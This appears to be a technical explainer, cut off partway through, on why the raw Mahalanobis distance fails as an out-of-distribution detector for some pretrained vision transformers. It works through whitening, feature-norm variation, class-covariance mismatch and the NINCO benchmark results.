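# Feature normalisation and the failure of raw Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection in pretrained vision transformers

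## What is the Mahalanobis distance, and how does it detect unfamiliar images?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs of a kind that its training did not cover. An image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes, so if the list holds only animals, it will label a photograph of a car as an animal, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier, scores every image, and rejects those whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. It should accept in-distribution (ID) images, which are those that belong to the training classes. Depending on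 the application, the system may respond to a rejection by asking a human, steering towards a safe state, or declining to answer (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

The Mahalanobis distance, introduced by P. C. Mahalanobis in 1936, is one of the simplest scores for detecting unfamiliar images. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. Each point is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and each class has its own cloud. The method needs no retraining, has no settings to tune, and is still competitive. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks, using 655 images that have a wrong official label and show something outside the label list. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance that first scale the feature vectors to unit length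 came first on six of the eight networks, but even the best pairing of network and detector accepted 64% of these images as familiar. The plain distance works very well on some pretrained networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately, and this difference motivates most of the recent work on it.

### From image to feature vector

Most of the networks in question are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network turns each patch's pixels into a vector and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in the common "base" size. Each layer mixes information between patches through a mechanism called attention, then transforms each patch's vector separately. After the last layer, the network produces a single feature vector, $z$, either by averaging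 the patch vectors or by taking one extra vector, the class token, that was processed alongside them. In a base-size model, $z$ is 768 numbers long.

The final linear layer computes $\ell = W^\top z + b$ from the feature vector $z$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. This gives one number per class, called the logit, which is why $z$ is also commonly called the "pre-logit features". The softmax function then turns the logits into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The Mahalanobis distance uses $z$ and does not use the final layer.

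These networks usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large collection: ImageNet-21k with its roughly 21,000 labelled categories, or captioned pictures from the web, or pictures with no labels at all, where the task may be to fill in hidden patches. In fine-tuning, they go on training the same network on ImageNet-1k, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a fresh final layer for those classes. ImageNet-1k then serves as the in-distribution data. (A network may well have met an "OOD" object during pretraining, even with its correct label. In this literature OOD means outside the 1,000 classes, which is weaker than new to the network.)

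A checkpoint is a published set of trained weights, and one architecture can have many. In the checkpoint name `vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k`, the part before the dot gives the architecture, patch size and image size. The part after it describes the training, which was pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, with augreg, a recipe of data augmentation and regularisation that Steiner and colleagues published in 2022. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) points out that the best networks are pretrained on large datasets that are sometimes not public, so changing their training is rarely feasible. People who want an OOD detector for such a network mostly use a post-hoc one, which uses the trained weights unchanged.

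### The detector step by step

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis distance as a detector for deep networks. The computation starts from the feature vectors $z_i$ of the $N$ training images and their class labels $y_i$. For each class $c$, with $N_c$ training images, take the average feature vector:

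$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

Next, measure how the features spread around these class means, pooling all classes into one matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

The shared covariance matrix, which some papers call "tied", has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features in its other entries. It is computed from the difference between each image's features and the mean of its class, so differences between class means do not affect it.

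For a new image with feature vector $z$, the squared distance to class $c$ is

$$d_c(z) = (z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\hat\mu_c),$$

and the score is the distance to the nearest class, $D(z)=\min_c d_c(z)$. If $D(z)$ exceeds a threshold $T$, the detector rejects the image. Evaluators usually pick the $T$ that lets 95% of the ID test images through. Many papers put a minus sign in front so that a higher score means a more familiar image, which changes nothing of substance. With features exactly as the network gives them, $D$ is the raw Mahalanobis distance.

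All the interest lies in the inverse matrix $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. A covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $u_j$ (its eigenvectors), each with its own variance $\lambda_j$. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance in those terms, and a second way of writing it follows directly:

$$d_c(z)=\sum_{j}\frac{\big(u_j^\top (z-\hat\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}=\big\|\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\hat\mu_c)\big\|^2$$

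The right-hand side describes whitening, which multiplies every feature vector by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This shrinks the space along directions where the training features spread widely and stretches it along directions where they hardly spread. After whitening, the pooled training features have variance 1 around their class means in every direction, with no correlation between directions. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary straight-line distance to the nearest class mean.

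The middle expression shows that a displacement counts for more along a direction with low variance. A displacement of 0.5 adds 0.01 to the squared distance if the variance is 25, but adds 25 if the variance is 0.01. This is sensible because if the training images almost never vary in some direction, an image that does is suspicious. Averaged over the training set, each direction contributes exactly 1 to the squared distance from an image to its own class mean, so a base-size vision transformer, which has 768 feature dimensions, gives an average of 768. An image can look unremarkable in ordinary distance and still score far above 768 because of a few low-variance directions. Janiak and colleagues found that in one vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the low-variance directions accounted for most of the detector's best performance. Among the other networks, some needed only a few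 directions and others needed most of them.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the network produces only two features, and a class has its mean at $(0,0)$. The shared covariance and its inverse are

$$\hat\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1}=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two features tend to rise and fall together, so the cloud is a long ellipse with variance 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Two test images, A and B, lie at $(3,3)$ and $(2,-2)$, and a second class has its mean at $(8,8)$.

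| Image | Ordinary distance to class 1 | Squared Mahalanobis distance to class 1 | Squared Mahalanobis distance to class 2 | Score $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 3) | 4.24 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| B (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8.0 | 22.2 | 8.0 |

B is closer than A in ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is four times as large. Whitening divides distance in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. A lies 4.24 out along the diagonal, where the standard deviation is 3, so it moves in to 1.41. B lies 2.83 out across the diagonal, where the standard deviation is 1, so it stays where it was. If the class is Gaussian, about 37% of its members have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, and fewer than 2% have a larger one than B. A threshold of 6 on the squared distance, which accepts 95% of such a class, accepts A and rejects B.

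Each feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\approx 2.24$, so B's values of 2 and −2 are ordinary on their own. The combination of one high feature and one low feature is unusual, and a detector that tested each feature separately would miss it.

### The two assumptions

Lee and colleagues did not pick this distance only because it is convenient. They started from a link between softmax classifiers and Gaussian clouds. Suppose the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the same $\Sigma$ for every class, and suppose class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of all images. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of class $c$ given $z$ is then

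$$\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c$$

plus terms that are identical for all classes. The quadratic term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is among these, so it cancels. What remains is linear in $z$, which is exactly the form of a network's final layer followed by softmax. Gaussian clouds with one covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier.

The converse does not follow, since a linear layer can classify well on features of many shapes, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As support, they assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and on three datasets of small images this was about as accurate as softmax. The result is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the detector, because choosing the nearest class only compares an image's distances to the different classes, and $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$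 again cancels in that comparison. OOD detection depends on the size of the distance, which includes that term. A network could therefore pass the classification test and still produce distances that say little about whether an image is unfamiliar.

The detector thus rests on two assumptions, which Müller and Hein state separately:

- Within each class, the feature vectors follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution.
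- The covariance of that distribution is the same for all classes.

If both hold, the log of the probability density of class $c$ at $z$ is $-\tfrac12 d_c(z)$ plus a constant that does not depend on the class. Ranking images by $D$ is then the same as ranking them by the highest density that any class assigns to them, so a threshold on $D$ is a threshold on that density. If the classes differ in spread, the shared covariance is only a weighted average of their separate covariances. The distance is then too large for members of a wide class and too small for OOD images near a narrow class, so some of those images pass as familiar.

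Sharing the matrix still has a practical advantage. ImageNet-1k has about 1,200 training images per class, and a feature vector has 768 numbers or more. A covariance matrix estimated from so few images would be very noisy, and with longer feature vectors it might have no inverse. Pooling the classes gives 1.2 million images for estimating one matrix.

The 2018 detector also had two parts that researchers have since dropped. Lee and colleagues computed the distance at several layers of the network and combined the results with learned weights, and they altered each test image very slightly in the direction that shrank its distance. They tested the detector on a ResNet (a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with pictures of house numbers as OOD data. At a threshold that kept 95% of the ID images, the plain distance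 on the final features detected 54.5% of the OOD images, compared with 32.5% for softmax confidence and 86.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method. Adding both parts raised the figure to 96.4%, but for that result they had tuned the detector on sample images from the same OOD source. When they tuned it on artificially perturbed ID images instead, the figure fell to 75.8%. Researchers now use pre-logit features alone, as Müller and Hein note, so today's Mahalanobis detector is essentially the plain version that detected 54.5%, applied to much stronger networks.

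### Measuring a detector

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. If the threshold accepts 19 of 20 ID images and 3 of 10 OOD images, the FPR@95 is 30%. A lower value is better, and a detector that scored images at random would get 95%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random ID image as more familiar than a random OOD image, so random guessing gives 50%. Suppose three ID images have distances 1, 2 and 5, and two OOD images have distances 4 and 7. The ID image has the smaller distance in five of the six possible pairs (all but 5 and 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

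AUROC and FPR@95 can give quite different impressions. FPR@95 depends on the ID images with the largest distances, because they set the threshold, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the plain distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, which looks excellent, but a much less impressive FPR@95 of 45.5%. Papers also differ on which class they count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for the field, uses OOD images, whereas Rozumnyi and colleagues use ID images. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but counting OOD images as positive, taken literally, makes FPR@95 the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. The figures here follow the ID-positive convention.

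### Test sets and rival scores

Five test sets appear repeatedly in work on ImageNet-1k. Zhang and colleagues divide them into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD sets, which differ more plainly. Because the 1,000 classes are so varied, it is hard to judge from the labels alone which sets are near, so the researchers grouped them by how hard the images are to detect in practice.

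| Test set | What it contains | Images | Group | Share that is really ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 64 classes, chosen to be difficult, every image checked by hand | 5,879 | near | none intended |
| SSB-hard | 980 ImageNet-21k categories close in meaning to ImageNet-1k classes | 49,000 | near | 41.6% |
| iNaturalist | 110 species of plant | 10,000 | far | 2.5% |
| OpenImages-O | varied web photographs, selected one by one | 17,632 | far | 4.9% |
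| Textures | objects and surfaces showing 47 kinds of pattern | 5,640 | far | 25.6% |

The last column comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who checked 400 random images from each of the older sets and counted those that showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes. Images of striped textures, for instance, often show zebras. There are enough of these hidden ID images to affect results. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would also accept most of those in SSB-hard, so its measured FPR@95 there would be around 40%. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to remove this problem, and it is probably the most trustworthy of the five sets for comparing detectors.

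Researchers usually compare the Mahalanobis distance with three other scores. Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class, and a low value suggests an OOD image. The nearest-neighbour score, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), scales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from the test image to its $k$-th nearest training image, without assuming anything about the shape of the clouds. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, compares the size of the logits with the length of the part of the feature vector that falls outside the main directions of the training data. The relative Mahalanobis distance, a close variant of the original detector, subtracts from each class distance the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to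 all the training features.

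## Why does variation in feature norm distort the distance?

The feature norm $\|z\|$ is the Euclidean length of an image's feature vector. Müller and Hein found that in most networks where the raw Mahalanobis distance works badly, the norm varies much more from image to image than a Gaussian model with a shared covariance allows. They see this as the main reason for the failures. The harm comes from differences in norm between images and between classes, not from the norm's average size.

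### A common scale cancels out

Suppose every feature vector of a network becomes $k$ times as long. The class means also become $k$ times as long, and the shared covariance, which consists of squares and products of features, grows by $k^2$. The squared distance is then

$$(kz-k\hat\mu_c)^\top(k^2\hat\Sigma)^{-1}(kz-k\hat\mu_c)=\frac{k^2}{k^2}\,(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c)=d_c(z).$$

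A network with an average feature norm of 300 can therefore give the same scores as one with an average norm of 3, and dividing all features by their average norm would not change the scores. Rotating the features or stretching some of their coordinates makes no difference either, because replacing $z$ by $Mz$ for any invertible matrix $M$ turns $\hat\Sigma$ into $M\hat\Sigma M^\top$, and $M$ cancels in the distance.

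No single matrix $M$ can multiply each image's features by a different factor, or undo that scaling, because $M$ applies the same transformation to every image. The shared covariance can describe how much each feature varies and how features vary together, but not that some images, or some whole classes, have a larger overall scale than others.

### Two classes on different scales

In a simple example, two classes have equally many training images and two uncorrelated features. Class A has its mean at $(10,0)$, with standard deviations of 2 horizontally and 1 vertically. Class B has its mean at $(-30,0)$, with standard deviations of 6 and 3. Class B is class A enlarged three times and pointed the other way, so within each class the norm varies by about 20% and the direction by about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees.

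The shared covariance averages the two classes' variances, which gives $(4+36)/2=20$ horizontally and $(1+9)/2=5$ vertically, values that fit neither class. For comparison, the last column below shows the squared distance computed with the nearest class's own covariance.

| Point | Score $D$ with shared covariance | Squared distance with the class's own covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image of A, at (12, 1) | 0.4 | 2 |
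| Ordinary image of B, at (−30, 6) | 7.2 | 4 |
| OOD image near A, at (10, 4) | 3.2 | 16 |
| OOD image at the origin, (0, 0) | 5.0 | 25 |

The OOD image at $(10,4)$ is four standard deviations from the class it most resembles, and the B image is two from its own class. The shared covariance reverses this order and gives the OOD image the smaller distance, so no threshold can reject the OOD image and keep the B image.

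If both classes are Gaussian, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is about 8.3, and the detector accepts both OOD images. The inflated distances of B's images raise the threshold, so the detector accepts points even farther from A. It rejects a point directly above A's mean only if the point is more than 6.4 of A's standard deviations away. It also rejects about one B image in ten and practically no A images.

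Classes with long features also disproportionately affect the shared covariance, because variance grows with the square of length. If B made up only 10% of the training images, it would still contribute half of the shared vertical variance.

The example assumes that a class's spread grows in proportion to the length of its features, which need not be true of real classes. Spread can also differ for other reasons, such as one class showing a more varied set of objects than another. Researchers knew about differences in spread well before the recent work on norms. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) concluded from plots of class features that one covariance could not describe every class, and fitted a separate Gaussian to each. The recent work claims that much of the mismatch comes from the norm.

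### What happens to a feature vector as it shrinks

To isolate the effect of the norm on a single image, keep the direction of its feature vector and multiply its length by a factor $\alpha\ge 0$. The squared distance to class $c$ is a quadratic in $\alpha$:

$$d_c(\alpha z)=\alpha^2\,z^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z\;-\;2\alpha\,z^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c\;+\;\hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c.$$

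The first term contains the squared length of $z$ after whitening. The second depends on how well the whitened $z$ lines up with the whitened class mean. The third is the squared length of the whitened class mean, which doesn't depend on the image.

When $\alpha$ is large, the first term dominates, so the distance grows with the square of the norm and the detector eventually rejects the image, whatever its direction. When $\alpha$ is zero, only the third term is left, and the score is

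$$D(0)=\min_c\;\hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c.$$

The detector accepts the origin, a feature vector of all zeros, as a familiar image whenever this number is no larger than the threshold $T$. This happens even if only one class mean out of 1,000 has a squared whitened length no larger than $T$.

If the features have 1,024 dimensions and both Gaussian assumptions hold, the squared distance from an image to its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with 1,024 degrees of freedom. Its mean is 1,024, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\cdot1024}\approx 45$, and 95% of images fall below about 1,100. The detector therefore accepts the origin if some class mean has a squared whitened length under about 1,100.

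In a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, after whitening, nearly all of a class's images lie in a thin shell about 32 units ($\sqrt{1024}$) from the class mean. The detector accepts everything within about 33 units, including the interior, where there are practically no training images. A squared distance of 600 is more than nine standard deviations below the average, so a genuine member of the class would almost never have it, but the detector accepts it because it only checks whether a distance is too large.

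Suppose the nearest class mean has a squared whitened length of 600. An ordinary image of that class then has a squared whitened length of about $600+1024=1624$. Now take an OOD image with a similar value, 1,500, whose feature vector lines up only weakly with the class mean, so that $z^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c=300$. Its squared distance is $1500\alpha^2-600\alpha+600$:

| Scaling factor $\alpha$ | Squared distance | Decision at $T=1100$ |
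|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,400 | reject |
| 1 | 1,500 | reject |
| 0.8 | 1,080 | accept |
| 0.5 | 675 | accept |
| 0 | 600 | accept |

At its original length, the image's feature vector is well over the threshold. Shortening it by 20% brings it under the threshold, although its direction is unchanged and so it resembles the class no more than before. The detector accepts a solid ellipsoid around each class. If that ellipsoid contains both the shortened vector and the origin, it also contains every point between them, so the vector is still accepted if it is shortened further.

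### How much should the norm vary?

None of this would matter much if norms hardly varied, and under the Gaussian assumption they should hardly vary. Müller and Hein prove a lemma to this effect. If a feature vector $X$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its squared norm has the average

$$\mathbb E\,\|X\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2,$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances. For any $\epsilon>0$,

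$$P\Big(\big|\,\|X\|^2-\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)-\|\mu\|^2\,\big|\ge\epsilon\Big)\le\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\|X\|^2)}{\epsilon^2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\|X\|^2)=2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)+4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu.$$

The proof rotates the features to align them with the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. This rotation leaves the norm unchanged and makes the coordinates independent, with means $m_i$ and variances $\lambda_i$. The squared norm is therefore a sum of independent terms, one per dimension, each with variance $2\lambda_i^2+4m_i^2\lambda_i$. Adding these variances gives the variance above (the paper writes it as a longer sum that simplifies to this), and Chebyshev's inequality gives the bound. When many dimensions contribute similar amounts, the mean of the squared norm grows in proportion to their number but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the relative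 variation shrinks.

With 1,024 dimensions, a variance of 1 in each, and a class mean with $\|\mu\|^2=1024$, the squared norm averages 2,048. Its variance is $2\cdot1024+4\cdot1024=6144$, so its standard deviation is about 78, or 3.8% of the average. The norm itself varies by about half that percentage. It averages about 45 and typically differs from that by less than 1.

Real features don't have equal variance in every direction, and the norm concentrates less when a few directions hold most of the variance. But the variance would have to be very unequal for the norm to vary much. If the same total variance were confined to 50 of the 1,024 directions, and the class mean had no special alignment with them, the norm would still vary by only about 5%.

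### What the features of SwinV2-B look like

Müller and Hein closely examined one failing network, SwinV2-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and produces feature vectors of 1,024 numbers. It classifies ImageNet-1k with 87.1% accuracy, but its FPR@95 on NINCO with the raw Mahalanobis distance is 58.2%. They compared it with ViT-B/16 augreg, a base-size vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe, which has a lower accuracy of 84.5% but an FPR@95 of only 31.3%.

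For each class, the researchers drew artificial feature vectors from a Gaussian with that class's estimated mean and the shared covariance, then compared their norms with those of the real training features. Because the simulation uses the detector's own covariance, it accounts for variances that differ between directions. The simulated norms stayed close to their averages, as the lemma predicts. The real norms varied much more, both within classes and between class averages, and had heavy tails, with extreme values far more common than under a Gaussian. By contrast, the augreg model's norms behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

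The excess variation between classes counts against the assumption of equal covariances. The average squared norm of class $c$ is exactly $\|\hat\mu_c\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma_c)$, where $\hat\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of that class alone. The simulation used the correct class means, so if a class's average squared norm differs from the simulated one, its total variance must differ from the shared one. The excess variation within classes counts against the Gaussian assumption itself, because the norm of a high-dimensional Gaussian is concentrated whether the class is wide or narrow. The comparison involves no OOD images, so it can show that the model is wrong but not that this error causes the poor detection.

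**Quantile plots.** Next, the researchers subtracted from each training feature vector its class mean, measured the result along three directions, and divided by the standard deviation. They plotted the sorted values against those expected from a Gaussian, so that Gaussian data would follow a straight diagonal. The values for SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another vision transformer on which the raw distance does poorly, left the diagonal at the ends, with far more extreme values than a Gaussian would give. The values for the augreg model stayed close to the line.

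Müller and Hein take this as further evidence that features within a class are not Gaussian. The plots are weaker evidence for this than the norms, because they pool all the classes. In the two-class example, both classes are exactly Gaussian, with vertical standard deviations of 1 and 3. When they are pooled, 1.3% of the images lie more than three overall standard deviations from their class mean, compared with 0.27% for a single Gaussian. A pooled plot would therefore show heavy tails even though only the equal-covariance assumption fails.

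Statisticians call data of this kind a Gaussian scale mixture. As *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the model, a common random factor multiplies a set of Gaussian variables, and dividing by an estimate of that factor recovers them. If the norm acts as the common factor in pretrained networks, it would explain the heavy tails and suggest dividing by the norm as a remedy. But heavy tails alone don't show that the norm causes them, since individual features can have heavy tails of their own.

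**Deviation of class variances.** To test the equal-covariance assumption more directly, Müller and Hein compared each class's covariance $\hat\Sigma_i$ with the shared one, after whitening:

$$A_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_i-\hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Whitening makes the pooled variance 1 in every direction, so along a unit vector $u$ the variance of class $i$ is $1+u^\top A_iu$. If $u^\top A_iu=0.5$, the class has 50% more variance in that direction than the detector assumes. The deviation score is the average of the square of this quantity over all directions, and then over all classes. For one class in $d$ dimensions it equals

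$$\mathbb E_u\big[(u^\top A_iu)^2\big]=\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_i^2)+\operatorname{tr}(A_i)^2}{d(d+2)}.$$

SwinV2-B scores 0.26, DeiT3-B 0.24 and the augreg model 0.05. The square root of the score is the typical relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance in a random direction, which is about 51% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the augreg model. Sampling error explains almost none of this difference. With about 1,200 training images per class, Gaussian classes with equal covariances would score about 0.002, so even the augreg model doesn't satisfy the assumption of equal covariances.

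By this formula, differences in the shape of the class clouds contribute very little to the score in 1,024 dimensions. To reach 0.26 through shape alone, a class would have to concentrate its variance in about eight whitened directions. Most of the score for SwinV2-B therefore probably comes from $\operatorname{tr}(A_i)$, which reflects the overall size of a class's cloud. This trace is also the difference between 1,024 and the average squared distance of the class's training images from their own mean. For a typical class in SwinV2-B, that average would be about 500 above or below 1,024, so a single threshold can't suit all classes.

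The images that the detector wrongly rejects fit this account. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID test images, the rejected 5% came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If rejections were random, about 920 classes would lose at least one of their 50 test images. Not all of the gap is due to the covariance, because some classes contain more unusual or mislabelled photographs than others, which would also concentrate the rejections.

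A high deviation score doesn't reliably predict poor detection, however. Müller and Hein report both figures for several base-size networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Five of them are enough to show the problem (augreg2 shares the augreg model's pretraining but not its fine-tuning):

| Checkpoint | Deviation score | FPR@95 on NINCO, raw distance |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 augreg | 0.05 | 31.3% |
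| ViT-B/16 augreg2 | 0.14 | 69.8% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 31.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 30.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 58.2% |

EVA02-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, have scores close to that of SwinV2-B but detect OOD images as well as the augreg model does. The augreg2 model has a much lower score and the worst detection of the five. Unequal class variances don't explain which networks fail, though they may well make each network's detection worse than it could be. Detection also depends on where the OOD images fall in feature space, which no statistic of the training features alone can capture.

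**Correlation between norm and score.** For the last of these diagnostics, which does include OOD images, Müller and Hein plotted each test image's feature norm against its Mahalanobis distance in SwinV2-B. Images with larger norms had larger distances in both ImageNet and NINCO, so OOD images with small norms were mistaken for in-distribution ones. The same correlation appeared in a ConvNeXt and in a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, but not in the augreg model.

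Feature norm and Mahalanobis distance would be somewhat correlated even if the Gaussian model were perfect. In the numerical case above, with variance 1 in each of 1,024 dimensions, the correlation between squared norm and squared distance within a class is 0.58, because an image far from its class mean also tends to be far from the origin. This correlation is harmless there because the norms differ by only about 2%. The problem in SwinV2-B is that the correlation is strong and the norms also vary widely. A plot of distance against norm can't separate the effect of the norm from that of anything else that changes with it. For instance, images with small feature norms might also have features that point in less distinctive directions.

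### Sources of variation other than the norm

Janiak and colleagues agree that variation in norm "can dominate the covariance fit" and make ID and OOD scores overlap more. Their own analysis shows that it is not the whole story. They write the squared distance as a product of two factors. With $\delta=z-\hat\mu_c$ for the displacement from the class mean,

$$d_c(z)=\|\delta\|^2\cdot W(z),\qquad W(z)=\frac{\delta^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

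The first factor, the size, is the ordinary squared distance from the class mean. The second, the stretch, depends only on the direction of the displacement, and is large when the displacement runs along directions with low variance. In the elongated cloud of the report's first worked example, the point at $(3,3)$ has size 18 and stretch 1/9, and the point at $(2,-2)$ has size 8 and stretch 1. (Size is not the same thing as the feature norm, which measures length from the origin, though a change in norm usually changes the size.)

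Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance of the log-distance over ID images splits exactly into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log d)=\operatorname{Var}(\log\|\delta\|^2)+\operatorname{Var}(\log W)+2\operatorname{Cov}(\log\|\delta\|^2,\log W).$$

Janiak and colleagues found that both variances differ a lot between networks and that the covariance is usually negative. Images far from their class mean in ordinary distance tend to lie along high-variance directions, where the Mahalanobis distance gives displacements less weight, so the two factors partly cancel. A network can therefore have large variation in size and still produce fairly stable distances. Variation in stretch alone can also make distances unstable. When the researchers rotated the displacements, which leaves their lengths unchanged, the variation in stretch changed as their formula predicted.

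This may partly explain why the deviation score and the FPR@95 correspond so poorly across networks, although nobody has tested that link directly.

### Changing only the norm of the OOD images

Müller and Hein tested whether the norm itself changes the detector's decisions, which the correlation between norm and score can't establish. They multiplied the features of every NINCO image by a factor $\alpha$ and left the ImageNet features alone. This did not change the class means, the shared covariance, the threshold or the direction of any OOD feature vector.

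With SwinV2-B, the detector accepts 58.2% of the NINCO images at $\alpha=1$. The share falls as $\alpha$ increases, reaching zero at $\alpha=2$. From about half the original norm down to $\alpha=0$, where every image has the same zero vector, the detector accepts all the images.

This shows that changing the norm alone, with the direction fixed, can change whether SwinV2-B's detector accepts an image. Müller and Hein say that accepting everything near the origin contradicts the picture of tight clusters around the class means. But tightness is relative to the width of the accepted region, which is large and mostly empty in 1,024 dimensions. In the quadratic, acceptance at $\alpha=0$ means that at least one of SwinV2-B's class means has a squared whitened length below the threshold.

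The experiment is less informative about why SwinV2-B does worse than other networks. Because the squared distance is quadratic in $\alpha$, any Mahalanobis detector rejects every image once $\alpha$ is large enough. A network with perfectly Gaussian features would therefore give much the same result as at $\alpha=2$, though perhaps at a different factor. The result at $\alpha=0$ requires only a class mean close enough to the origin, which is also consistent with the Gaussian assumptions. Müller and Hein describe the experiment only for SwinV2-B. Running it on the augreg model would show whether the detector also accepts the origin when a network's feature norms are well behaved. If it does, the difference between the two networks must lie in how often real images produce short feature vectors, or in the fit itself.

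Some real inputs do produce small feature norms. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a set of synthetic "unit tests", such as plain black images, single-colour images and noise, partly because a broken camera could produce similar images. These should be the easiest OOD images to detect, yet many detectors that do well on photographs miss them. With the raw Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2 failed 10 of the 17 tests, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each. Müller and Hein measured the norms of such images and found them fairly small in most networks, probably because an image with little variation activates the network only weakly. The explanation is convincing for these inputs: their small norms put the feature vectors close to the origin, in a region that the detector accepts.

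Failures on photographs are harder to explain. In several of the networks that Müller and Hein plotted, NINCO images tend to have larger norms than ImageNet images, which should make them easier to reject. Short feature vectors can therefore account for only some of the NINCO images that the detector misses. It may miss the rest because the training features vary in norm, which widens the shared covariance around the narrower classes and raises the threshold, as in the two-class example. Scaling the OOD features changes neither the covariance nor the threshold, so testing this explanation requires changing the norms of the training features as well.

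## Which pretrained models are affected, and what in their training makes the difference?

Raw Mahalanobis distance works very well on base-size and large vision transformers trained with the augreg recipe on ImageNet-21k, but much worse on many networks that classify just as accurately. Its performance depends heavily on how a network was pretrained and fine-tuned, even among networks with the same architecture. Nobody has yet identified which step of training keeps the feature norms of augreg models steady.

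### The NINCO study

Bitterwolf and colleagues documented the inconsistency in the 2023 study that introduced the NINCO test set. They took 35 of its 64 classes from a collection of species photographs, and the rest mostly from sets of food, places and household objects or from new web searches. For each class, they checked dictionary definitions and species taxonomies for overlap with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then looked at every image, using a classifier's top five guesses as a reminder, and removed any that showed or might have shown an object from one of those classes.

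They paired 26 classifiers with eleven detectors. Their main figure is the FPR@95 for each NINCO class, averaged over classes, so a clam with 31 images counts as much as a salamander with 176. These are seven of the classifiers:

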